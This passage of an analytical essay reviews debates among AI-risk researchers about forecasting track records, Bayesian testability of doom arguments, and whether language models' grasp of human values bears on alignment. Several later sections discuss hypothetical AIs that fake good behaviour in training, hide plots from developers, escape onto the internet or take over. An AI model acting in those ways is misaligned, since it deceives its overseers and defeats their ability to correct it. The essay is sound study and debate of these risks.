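Rob Bensinger of MIRI, speaking for himself, defended Yudkowsky against both critics but conceded several points. He agreed that Yudkowsky had been wrong about when nanotechnology would arrive, by about as much as Eric Drexler, the field's leading authority. He called the young Yudkowsky's faith in his institute's first AI design "very dumb". He also thought Yudkowsky should lose credit for not foreseeing the success of deep learning, which Amodei and DeepMind's Shane Legg had foreseen. But he doubted that Yudkowsky always expects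 technology too soon, noting that Yudkowsky had expected AI to master Go later than Shulman had expected. Yudkowsky's lost bet against AlphaGo fits this reply, since he underestimated AI in that case.

Bensinger mainly objected that Jotto had refused to count Yudkowsky's informal successes as a track record, but then shared Garfinkel's list of equally informal failures. Bensinger gave the example of the chemist Linus Pauling, whose discoveries and bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C are both evidence about his judgement, although neither took the form of probabilities. Jotto replied that Garfinkel's list wasn't a track record either, but that when someone without a scored record claims to anticipate things well, it is reasonable to point out unscored statements that seem wrong.

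Jotto's answer justifies using Garfinkel's list, but it also means Yudkowsky's informal successes deserve some weight. Jotto could still say that vague successes are easier to invent afterwards than failures, since people have a motive to reinterpret their own words generously. But Yudkowsky's critics also have a motive to reinterpret his words ungenerously.

The two men's practical advice was more alike than their tone suggests. Bensinger, too, wished that Yudkowsky, Hanson, Christiano, Hassabis and Amodei had published explicit probabilities around 2010, but he expected to learn less from such forecasts. He guessed that a hundred forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would provide only 1–10% of the evidence for judging how well somebody reasons about AGI. He made an exception for anyone who predicted machine learning extremely well for years, because he and Yudkowsky think this is very hard.

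Bensinger also argued that Yudkowsky had called Metaculus wrong on only one unusually hard question, and that a physicist can reasonably do the same on a question about physics without a forecasting record on other subjects. Christiano thought this was too generous. He seems right that Yudkowsky's jibe about people surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3 was a general claim about who forecasts better.

Ngo raised a different objection to Garfinkel. He thought anyone who makes big claims in a new field will get some of them wrong, and that people who say little have fewer mistakes to find. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take the general direction of his views seriously. Shah replied that the exact probabilities matter to people making decisions. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, work on preventing extinction by pandemic makes a difference in only one case in 10,000.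 Other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's considered figure was lower, perhaps about 95%, but even then the work would make a difference in only one case in 20, compared with one in two at 50%. A researcher looking for ideas can follow Ngo's advice more easily than a funder, who has to choose between causes.

### Christiano's own record

Hardly anyone in these arguments meets Jotto's four conditions. A later reviewer of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* agreed with its main point but thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky, since relatively few people in the community have significant forecasting records.

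Christiano said that Yudkowsky was mediocre at prediction and overconfident about it. He didn't claim to be exceptional himself, but he recalled two of his own forecasts in support. He said that in 2013 he had expected programs to beat the best Go players within a few years, because the trend he was extending reached expert level in 2017 or 2018. He also said that, inside OpenAI, he had given at least a 25% chance that language models would improve with size as well as they did in GPT-3. He acknowledged that others shouldn't find these examples particularly convincing. He could point to a document containing the Go trend, but he cited no probability from it, and his forecast about language models wasn't public.

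His public forecasts are clearer but very few. Four from 2021 and 2022 have numbers and fairly clear results. He gave an 8% chance to Olympiad gold, which happened. He also gave 4% to the hardest problem, one in three to Tesla's full self-driving in 2024, and 10% to Waymo operating in about half of the big American cities if Tesla failed, none of which happened.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Christiano's score on these four is 0.24, which looks poor, but it would have been an excellent-looking 0.03 without the gold. A record that depends this heavily on one event doesn't meet the condition of having enough forecasts to rule out luck.

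Yudkowsky has made even fewer forecasts that can be scored. He gave AI a 16% chance of winning the Olympiad gold, and he lost his 2016 bets on AlphaGo and Trump. His bet with Caplan is still open. One reader credited him with buying shares on 23 March 2020, the day the stock market reached its low for the year, but a single well-timed purchase may just be luck.

Some readers defended Yudkowsky for staying off Metaculus. One complained that the site had penalized people who didn't keep updating their forecasts and had sometimes awarded points whichever way they bet. These are reasons to use another scoring system, and Jotto said that even a confidence interval posted elsewhere would be a huge improvement. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano has published enough forecasts to show that he predicts AI better than the other. This is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky, because he has relied more on the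 claim that he predicts better.

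## The complaint that pessimism predicts too little before catastrophe

Richard Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky made few checkable forecasts partly because the theory behind his pessimism implied very little that anyone could check before it was too late. Ngo asked him about this twice in the 2021 conversations.

### What has the theory predicted?

The theory is expected utility theory, which describes an agent that gives each possible outcome a value, estimates how likely each action is to produce it, and picks the action with the best average result. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can solve many new and difficult problems will choose its actions in roughly this way, whatever its developers intended. If the outcomes it values exclude people, he expects it to work against them competently.

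In the September discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky said the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Evolution shaped human brains for life on the savanna, and the same brains later got people to the Moon. He took this to show that planning towards a goal is a simple pattern that carries over to completely new problems. Ngo answered that he was asking for successful predictions, and that Apollo wasn't one.

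Yudkowsky said such predictions are rare because people usually already know from common sense what the theory would predict. His example was evolutionary psychology, which implies that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. An imaginary sceptic objects that he doesn't enjoy dressing up for dates, and when told that the prediction is about orgasms, he complains that everybody already knew that. But no other theory of the mind specifically implies it, and organisms might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of expected utility theory, which implies that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them making it.

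Ngo agreed that explaining known facts is some evidence for a theory. But he thought people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits existing data, and that advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to be useful in unexpected places. Probability theory, for example, led to the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could claim credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as those for deciding when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought such credit would be too easy to earn and not very relevant to what goes on inside an AI.

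Yudkowsky also denied that he was treating the theory as proven physics. He would just tell someone who proposed a perpetual motion machine that they couldn't build one, without debating it. About AI, he says how things look to him and stays "on the lookout for a miracle". He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north but walks less confidently than he would with a map. Ngo answered that he thought people were less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so weaknesses in the theory that implied they were lost mattered to the argument.

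A reader of the transcript later offered the sort of prediction Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn one nutrient into another, and back again, by several chemical routes. If evolution has made a bacterium use its resources efficiently, it should be possible to assign a value to every substance in the cell so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Biologists could test this, though the reader hadn't seen any results. If the prediction held, it would support the idea that selection produces consistent preferences, but it wouldn't show what a trained AI will prefer, which the case for pessimism also depends on.

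In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky answered, "Not especially that come to mind?" He thought he wasn't supposed to know such things, except in "a rare flash of predictability".

Ngo and Yudkowsky then looked for an experiment that could distinguish between their views. Ngo imagined a successor to GPT-3 that could debate competently with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said a model could do that by rephrasing arguments from the internet, without being able to do any science. He also would not be impressed if an AI wrote papers that passed peer review, since three MIT students had already fooled journals with computer-generated nonsense. Ngo thought this was a reasonable position, but it made tests harder to find.

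Yudkowsky did make one firmer prediction. Ngo expected narrow AI to become better at scientific research than a person of very low intelligence before anyone built general AI. Yudkowsky suspected it wouldn't, which Ngo called a strong prediction. Language models have since produced research mathematics, which may support Ngo's view, though Yudkowsky could answer that those models are no longer narrow, and the two never agreed on how to tell whether a model is narrow.

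### The complaint as an argument

Ngo's worry can be set out in five steps:

1. Until shortly before a catastrophe, Yudkowsky's pessimism gives almost any observation about the same probability as less pessimistic views do.
2. An observation supports one view over another only if the first view gave it a higher probability.
3. So observations before that point can hardly favour pessimism.
4. Yudkowsky is nevertheless much more confident of catastrophe than most researchers.
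5. So his extra confidence must rest on something else.

This complaint doesn't show that pessimism is false. If no observation before the catastrophe can favour pessimism, none can count against it either. A reader who starts out giving pessimism a 40% chance should still give it 40% just before the catastrophe if every observation until then has a likelihood ratio of one. Getting to 95% would take nearly five bits of evidence, all of which would have to come from theoretical arguments or from facts people already knew, such as the history of human evolution.

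The first premise is slightly too strong, because Yudkowsky does expect more sudden breaks in AI trends than Christiano does, even though they couldn't turn this difference into a bet. The argument also counts against Yudkowsky only if theoretical arguments about an unbuilt technology are too unreliable to justify near-certainty, and most of the disagreement is about whether they are. Soares, who was moderating, suspected that Ngo and Yudkowsky differed over what people may conclude from a given set of observations, and that this might be why Yudkowsky's probabilities were so much more concentrated than Ngo's.

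In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that current training methods will give AIs strange preferences and that, once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a review by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), made the harshest version of the complaint two months later. Barnett and Besiroglu are the forecasters who lost the bets on seven AI milestones. All three reviewers founded Mechanize, whose business could hardly survive the policies the book recommends.

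Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to imply something testable about AI systems that come before an unfriendly superintelligence, and they think it doesn't. They don't ask for proof that such a superintelligence already exists. But they also write that the theory would most naturally lead people to expect AIs that plot to kill everyone, and that users rarely if ever catch an AI doing so. These objections are hard to combine, because if the theory implies visible plots, it is testable and has done badly so far. Barnett and colleagues answer that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever new evidence seems to go against it, or that it was always too vague for evidence to count against it.

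A milder review in Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven. It said Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. That criticism is easier to defend, since people can accept it and still think the danger is large.

### Christiano's version

Christiano had made a similar complaint during the 2021 search for near-term bets. In the discussion between Christiano and colleagues, Rob Bensinger quoted him as telling Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's model predicts "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand".

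In June 2022, after Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Christiano (2022) repeated his challenge in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* to name questions on which Yudkowsky's intuitions would produce better forecasts than his own. He added that if there are none, people should be very sceptical that the last 20 years supported those intuitions as strongly as Yudkowsky seems to think, or should at least ask for an explanation.

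Christiano allowed that someone can have good intuitions without a forecasting record. A mathematician may have an excellent sense of which theorems are true just from having proved many similar ones. But if two mathematicians disagree, they should settle it by trying to prove the theorem. Likewise, if Yudkowsky's intuitions come from arguments, he should write out the arguments so that others can attack them.

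One of Christiano's examples concerns AI that learns by imitating human thought. Yudkowsky is fairly confident that nobody can make a powerful system this way, because too much of human thinking is hidden. Christiano thought five years of progress in language models had raised the chance that such systems would be economically competitive when transformative AI arrives to about 50%. He suspected that Yudkowsky should have lost credit over this, but couldn't tell, because Yudkowsky hadn't given a forecast. Another example is Yudkowsky's claim that AIs will cooperate by examining one another's code. Christiano thought Yudkowsky often identifies something that matters in the long run and asserts, without argument, that it will matter early on. Such claims concern a later period, so no evidence conflicts with them yet, which is part of why Christiano considered Yudkowsky's record impossible to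 assess.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also wrote that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nobody will have to solve it until it is too late. He concluded that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning to answer some of the biggest questions. He therefore can't fault Yudkowsky just for relying on arguments. He objects instead that Yudkowsky also claims that experience supports his view, and that Yudkowsky's arguments are too loose to justify his confidence in them.

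### Predicting the ending without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some endings are easier to predict than the events leading up to them, a distinction reflected in the title of their book's introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". A third of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that wipes out humanity, but they don't offer it as a forecast. *Resources for Part II*, from the book's online supplement, explains that each turn in such a story may be plausible, but the whole story becomes very unlikely after a few of them. The outcome can still be "more predictable than the pathway" if many paths lead to it. For example, someone could give each of a hundred different stories a 0.9% chance and be 90% sure of the ending they all share.

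Yudkowsky made this point with chess in an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. When the world champion Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary opponent, Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows Kasparov's goal and how well Kasparov plays. This is a real forecast, since a vast number of possible final positions would prove it wrong.

The endpoint forecast that Kasparov would win was reasonable because he had beaten many strong players, the rules of chess don't change, and everybody knew he wanted to win. If people knew that a superintelligent AI wanted something incompatible with human survival, expecting it to succeed would be much like expecting Kasparov to win. But chess provides no evidence about what the AI will want, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to establish that separately, and they rely mainly on a comparison between AI training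 and evolution. Christiano considers that comparison weak because people can deliberately shape what an AI learns, and he thinks animal breeding would be a better comparison.

An endpoint forecast can also deserve trust before it has any successes of its own. A reader of the 2021 conversations gave the example of the Phillips curve. Economists had fitted this curve to past data on inflation and unemployment, and it suggested that a country could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps separately argued that this trade-off would break down, because workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and adjust to it. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. People had some reason to believe the two economists beforehand, since their assumptions about how people respond to prices had held up elsewhere and they had identified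 what would make the trade-off fail. Yudkowsky also says what will go wrong, but his assumptions about how training shapes an AI's aims have much less independent support.

Someone who claims that nearly all paths end badly must have some idea of how many paths they have overlooked. Yudkowsky missed an important one in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He concentrated on AI that improves itself and didn't consider that developers might make rapid progress just by using enormous amounts of computing power. In their September discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to learn from this. Yudkowsky said his argument was correct but about the wrong subject, since he still thinks a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself explosively. Ngo said that any forecast based on such an argument depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else will make the argument less relevant. If somebody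 had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have trusted the old argument less.

Yudkowsky agreed there could be another revolution before general AI. But he thought expecting it to bring exactly the benefits people need was a mistake, like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matches your ticket. When Ngo pressed him for the probability that what he calls a miracle would save humanity, he said only that it was below 10%. He added that much of the reason for this low probability was that people seem too unprepared to take advantage of a miracle.

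Ngo seems right that a forecaster who has failed to predict one important path should be less sure of the outcome, though Yudkowsky is right that a surprise needn't be pleasant. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky has excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress, but he thought they were too abstract to capture the details on which a solution to alignment would depend. If those details can change the outcome, a forecaster who can't predict them can't be very sure of the outcome.

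### Good behaviour while failure is still survivable

Another reply is that success in controlling AI systems before a catastrophe is weak evidence about what will happen later. In 2022 Soares described the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to carry over to many new areas at once, but that whatever made it behave well won't. He draws an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but once people were clever enough to invent contraception, they used it. On this view, the methods that keep today's systems in line will fail at about the time the systems become dangerous.

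Soares gives the same answer to people who find chatbots reassuring. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking why helpful assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope, he began with human evolution. His book with Yudkowsky calls the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty. People can still correct an AI before the gap, but an AI that wants to kill them after it will succeed. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it. The book's supplement adds that slow progress wouldn't help much, just as someone who enslaves young dragons will eventually get roasted however slowly the dragons grow up.

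Christiano agrees with pessimists that, above some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of aims would behave well in training, because doing so lets them keep their influence over the world. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 90% chance that a given model will behave well in tests, and an optimist thinks it is 99%. Good behaviour then favours the optimist by a factor of only 1.1, or about a seventh of a bit of evidence. A million pleasant conversations with the same model wouldn't add much, because the same explanation would account for all of them.

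In the same figures, the pessimist expects bad behaviour 10% of the time and the optimist 1%, so seeing it favours the pessimist by ten to one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about the rule behind this, which is that the evidence people expect to see later limits what they should believe now. If a warning sign would raise somebody's fear, its absence has to lower it, at least a little. The book's supplement calls a chatbot's friendliness a noisy source of evidence, but lists six kinds of misbehaviour by current models as just what the theory predicts. Both claims can be true only if pessimists also accept that fewer such cases would have counted against them. Barnett and colleagues think those cases support the opposite conclusion.

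Barnett and colleagues compare suspecting an AI that seems friendly to suspecting a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office, they argue, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They are right that behaviour is not evidence for a theory merely because it fails to contradict it. But people trust the co-worker because they know from long experience that hardly anyone who brings in cookies is a poisoner, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could get away with such a plot.

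Time passing without incident counts against the "sharp left turn" if pessimists say roughly when they expect it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that an AI will turn on people within the next ten generations of models, and thinks it equally likely to happen in each. This person should be about 82% sure after five generations without incident (0.45 / 0.55) and about 47% sure after nine (0.09 / 0.19). The complaint applies in full to someone who never names a range, or keeps moving it, because they can avoid losing any confidence.

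In September 2021, Yudkowsky gave a rough upper limit on how capable an AI could get before it could turn itself into a strong superintelligence. He expected an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann to be able to do this, unless its developers had made it willing to accept correction. The further below that level an AI was, the less sure he was. A system clearly beyond von Neumann that didn't turn itself into a superintelligence would therefore be strong evidence against him. But this test comes at a stage when, if he is right, losing control would be fatal.

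In the same comments, Yudkowsky made a prediction that could be tested earlier. He thought it more likely than not that an AI would realise it could gain by taking over before it realised it should hide this. Developers might therefore see it plotting openly for a while. The plots would then disappear, and he expected the developers to congratulate themselves on their latest fix. They might not be able to tell from the AI's behaviour whether it had stopped plotting or learned to hide it. But if researchers could read an AI's reasoning reliably and never found a plot as it became more capable, that would count against his view.

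In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano disputes the claim that deception will stop people from seeing other problems in advance. He argues that researchers can study how an AI might learn to fake good behaviour and, if they solve that problem, go on to study the rest. He also doubts that an AI would get away with hiding its abilities, because training constantly favours systems that do impressive things. This is a good reason to expect warning of AIs' abilities but a weaker reason to expect warning of their goals, since an AI could do impressive work while waiting to act on its goals.

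Barnett and colleagues object that there is no sharp line between the time before AIs could take over and the time after. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in the same middle range, able to resist control in some situations but not others, while people could still notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky would answer that a sensible AI in that position would wait. But with many AIs in the middle range, some would presumably misjudge their chances and act too soon. Yudkowsky conceded in 2021 that a young and foolish AI might escape onto the internet, although he thought it sounded like the plot of a film. If many AIs passed through this range and none tried to escape or take over, pessimists ought to become less worried. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have published a list of such results with a probability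 for each.

Critics also dispute the evolutionary comparison. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes the essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* in its list of critiques. Ngo had raised a similar doubt with Yudkowsky in 2021. He thought humans had pulled ahead so suddenly partly because culture let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and that AI training wouldn't involve a comparable shift. Yudkowsky answered that AI's history will probably have strange thresholds too, and looks simple only because nobody knows it yet. That is a fair reason to expect some thresholds, but it doesn't show that an AI's abilities will cross one without its good behaviour carrying over.

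Some sceptics make the mistake that Soares warns about. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026) argues that language models only predict the next element in a sequence and cannot act in the world. That claim was out of date when the review appeared, because developers already let models use tools to carry out tasks. Even if true, it would have been weak evidence about what later systems will do.

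### Whether gradualism is any easier to test

Christiano had no bold near-term forecast in 2021 either. Gradualists had instead pointed to other technologies. AI Impacts had collected long historical records, including ship sizes and bridge lengths, and found that large sudden jumps were rare.

In the discussion between Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky didn't see what bridges had to do with AI. He compared this method to standing at the dawn of humanity and measuring how high various animals fly to work out whether a species would ever leave the atmosphere. Bensinger thought that even ten thousand such examples should count for very little compared with what people can observe about the intelligence of humans and GPT-3. Shulman replied that the records are relevant because they show that good ideas tend to arrive in many small pieces, in computer science as elsewhere. He accepted that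 progress could speed up enormously once AI helps to build AI, but argued that a single huge improvement in algorithms at that same moment would be a second unlikely event on top of the first.

Shulman's argument is a good reason to start out favouring gradual progress, but the records test a claim about technology in general, while he, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about a few years that haven't happened yet. Christiano's forecast that economic growth will speed up before the end also can't be seriously tested until late. He expects the world to become unrecognisable within years of AI having large effects, with a real chance that it takes only months. He also thinks a catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup that people have little chance to resist. An ordinary economy today is therefore weak evidence for either Christiano's view or Yudkowsky's.

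The two men differ in how much confidence they draw from so little testing. Christiano leaves room for a fast takeoff and thinks people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky is close to certain of disaster, so he needs much stronger arguments. A pessimist who gave catastrophe a 30% chance could accept all five steps of the complaint without changing that estimate.

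## Alignment as the thing to test: human values and model behaviour

Nearly all the forecasts that Yudkowsky and Christiano compared were about what AI would be able to do. Pessimists often reply that this is the wrong thing to test. Both camps expect AI to become far more capable than people, but they disagree about whether such an AI will pursue the aims its makers intend. Its abilities can't settle that disagreement, because two AIs with the same abilities could pursue different aims.

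If the reply is right, the Olympiad gold of 2025 is very weak evidence about alignment. A model with the aims its developers wanted would have tried to write correct proofs, but so would a model with different aims that benefited from doing well, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Consistent with this, Christiano did not include the chance that alignment would succeed among the beliefs he said a gold would change.

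The gold medal still matters indirectly, since faster progress leaves less time for alignment research. OpenAI's model also left Problem 6 blank instead of submitting a made-up proof. That is good behaviour and more directly relevant to alignment, but one problem is too few to test honesty.

If capability results can't count against pessimism about alignment, pessimists can't cite them as support for it. That includes AlphaGo and GPT-3, two capability results that Yudkowsky taunted people for being surprised by.

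### Barnett's charge

In October 2023, about seven months after conceding his bet on AI milestones, Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. His argument concerned value identification, which means giving a machine a function that rates outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. Getting an AI to pursue the outcomes the function rates highly is a separate task. Barnett was careful not to claim that MIRI's researchers had expected a superintelligent AI to be ignorant of human values.

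Barnett thought MIRI had considered both tasks hard, and that GPT-4 had nearly accomplished the first. It gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what users meant, even when they worded a request badly. He stressed that people could learn what it knew about human values just by asking, whereas an AI that merely understood those values might lie about them or stay silent.

One of Barnett's examples was Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone wishes for his mother to get far away from a burning building and a genie-like device hurls her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used a similar story from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett didn't expect language models to fail dramatically at tasks like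 filling a cauldron.

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the essay on wishes was about the AI's preferences. What people want is complicated, so developers have to get something complicated into those preferences, and he argued that they have no reliable way to put even something simple there. He said getting something complicated into the AI's predictions is much easier. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, because the machine would need them if it could exist, but having them is no reason to expect it to work.

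Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim he hadn't made. Soares also suspected at first that Barnett was making this claim, then apologised for having him repeat himself. A year later Barnett stood by his argument but thought he had worded it carelessly, so he restated it as a claim about behaviour. Around 2015, he said, many people in the field expected an AI to follow its instructions rigidly to some disastrous extreme, and language models usually don't do this.

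### What the older texts support

The texts the two sides cite support parts of both accounts. Soares warned in the abstract of his 2016 paper on value learning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. This is what MIRI's researchers say they always meant. But he also wrote in the paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

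The 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda has the same mixture. It warns that developers must build an AI to pursue the intended goals as well as to work them out. But it adds that nobody could plausibly write out human intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks, so an AI would have to learn them. In his talk, Soares likewise named two critical jobs: designing a good process for learning values, and making sure the AI really uses the result when it searches for the best action.

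Barnett pointed out that the genie in Bensinger's older essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", cares a great deal about the flawed objective its programmers wrote and is indifferent only to what they meant. From its title alone, the essay seems to support MIRI's position.

Barnett therefore seems right that MIRI presented choosing the objective as hard in itself, and Yudkowsky is right that MIRI never treated understanding human values as enough. The clearest mistake in the older writing is about the order of events. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." By 2023 GPT-4 could understand English sentences but was far from able to control the Earth. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early, and that this had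 changed some of their models of AI.

They disagree about how much the mistake matters. Soares put the problem of aiming an AI at any chosen goal at 80% or more of alignment, so fully working out what the goal should be would solve at most a fifth of it. Yudkowsky changed his mind somewhat, mostly towards pessimism. He called the arrival of AI through deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because nobody can easily see how such systems work. He considered the central role of language models a small update in favour of success, because developers might be able to make an AI think in readable sentences.

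Soares also reported a forecast of his own. He said that in late 2021 or early 2022, people from OpenAI or perhaps Anthropic suggested testing whether language models have trouble with ethical questions, and he predicted that such questions would be no harder than any others. That turned out about right, but he reported the conversation from memory after the result was known and gave no probability, so he can't get much credit for it.

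### Whether a system that knows also cares

One commenter framed the dispute in terms of program length. If human values are complicated, a developer can't expect to get them into an AI by luck, but a program can now contain a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary of his position. A critic replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would help align a superintelligence.

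Others thought this comparison unfair because a person on the phone would lack context and think too slowly, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and take part in every decision. That addresses speed, but not what happens when a very powerful system searches for plans that the model rates highly. Soares predicted that people would run into trouble if they found a "generally moral" direction inside GPT-4 and told an AGI to push in that direction. In his view, good answers to everyday dilemmas don't determine which distant futures are worth having.

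John Wentworth, another alignment researcher in the discussion, argued that a system's answers to moral questions reveal almost nothing about its aims. He imagined an unlimited computer that predicts text by simulating the physics of the whole universe from many starting points and keeping the simulations that match its data. It would answer a moral question much as a person would, but it would contain only simulated particles, with no concept of human values that a developer could pick out and make it pursue. GPT-4's similar answers therefore can't show on their own that it has such a concept.

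This is a good argument against relying on answers alone. It's weaker when applied to GPT-4, which isn't a physics simulator and has to use some compressed description of the world. Wentworth accepted that studies of a model's internal workings are the right kind of evidence and would be relevant if they found human-like concepts in a usable form. But he thought even then they would be very weak evidence about much more capable systems.

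Bensinger gave a reason to expect an AI to acquire accurate beliefs without the aims its developers intended. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, he wrote, because the same faults of reasoning hurt its performance in many subjects at once. Nothing comparable happens when its aims are wrong. Suppose developers want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds is the best way to do that. It would do as well in training as an AI that wanted diamonds.

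A reader who posts as 1a3orn replied that developers choose what to penalise, and can penalise an AI for bad conduct as readily as for false statements. The corrections become finer as the AI learns. For example, an AI that has learned never to lie will be penalised for telling the truth to a murderer. This is a fair description of how companies train language models, but it doesn't rule out Bensinger's pi-calculator, because an AI that behaves perfectly for the wrong reasons is never penalised.

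Another commenter thought the important factor was how complicated the intended goal is compared with the alternatives. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves its chance of emerging. If the intended goal takes 30 bits and an unwanted one takes 25, the unwanted one is 2^5, or 32, times as likely. A model with a better picture of the world might need ten fewer bits for each, but the odds would still be 32 to one. By this reasoning, GPT-4's grasp of morality is good news only if it reduced the bits needed for the intended goal more than the bits needed for the alternatives, and nobody had measured whether it did.

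All this makes the dispute hard to test, as one participant pointed out. Some pessimists claim that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them, and he asked what it would mean for that to be true or false. Pessimists who make this claim should be able to say what they would expect to see if it were false.

Vojta Kovarik was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, and thought the problem was getting powerful AI to care robustly. He would change his mind somewhat if developers could make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without separate filters on inputs and outputs. That hasn't clearly happened. In 2026, OpenAI still used separate classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests to GPT-6 Astra.

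Barnett offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do. He asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that people could do but models still wouldn't be able to do by 2028. Soares doubted that the question captured the disagreement, but eventually gave an answer. If a model trained only on text from before 1990 were asked what superintelligent machines should do, he thought it would not invent the indirect schemes that alignment researchers have proposed, such as having the AI work out what people would want if they knew more. He added that this tested the ability he meant only tangentially. If the model failed, that would support Soares's view slightly, but it would mostly show that the model couldn't do original philosophy.

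Soares has a stricter standard for alignment than most tests can check. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”*, he complains that when he describes the diamond problem, people suggest training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He wants a mind whose whole activity serves a goal that developers can choose. Carlsmith doubts that safety requires this. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would, yet people can still rely on them for real work. An AI with strange motives might similarly be safe enough. Carlsmith is more hopeful about that than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he shares their alarm at having to depend on it.

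### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Core views on AI safety*, published by the AI company Anthropic in March 2023, describes three kinds of scenario for how hard alignment could be. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model, and Anthropic's own variant, in which an AI does much of the rating according to written principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, alignment is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

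Yudkowsky's pessimism doesn't quite match the last of these. He says people aren't on course to succeed with their current techniques, which could also be true in an intermediate scenario where they fail to do the work.

Anthropic said that repeated failure of safety techniques would be a key sign of a pessimistic scenario. Success is harder to interpret, because the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that passed even tests designed to tempt it to misbehave might be safe, or it might be pretending to be. Anthropic thought it would be very difficult to tell these cases apart even with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and nearly impossible without it.

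Anthropic attached no probabilities to any of this, but invented ones show how odd the resulting evidence is. Suppose an onlooker initially considers the three scenarios equally likely, and a model takes a demanding set of behavioural tests.

| Scenario | Chance that the model passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90% | 45% | 10% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 15% | 70% |
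| Pessimistic | 80% | 40% | 20% |

Passing the test mostly rules out the middle scenario, but barely helps distinguish a solved problem from an AI that hides its aims well. Failing it favours the middle scenario, because visible misbehaviour would be unlikely in either of the other two. The figures would change if pessimists expected plenty of clumsy misbehaviour first, as Yudkowsky did in 2021.

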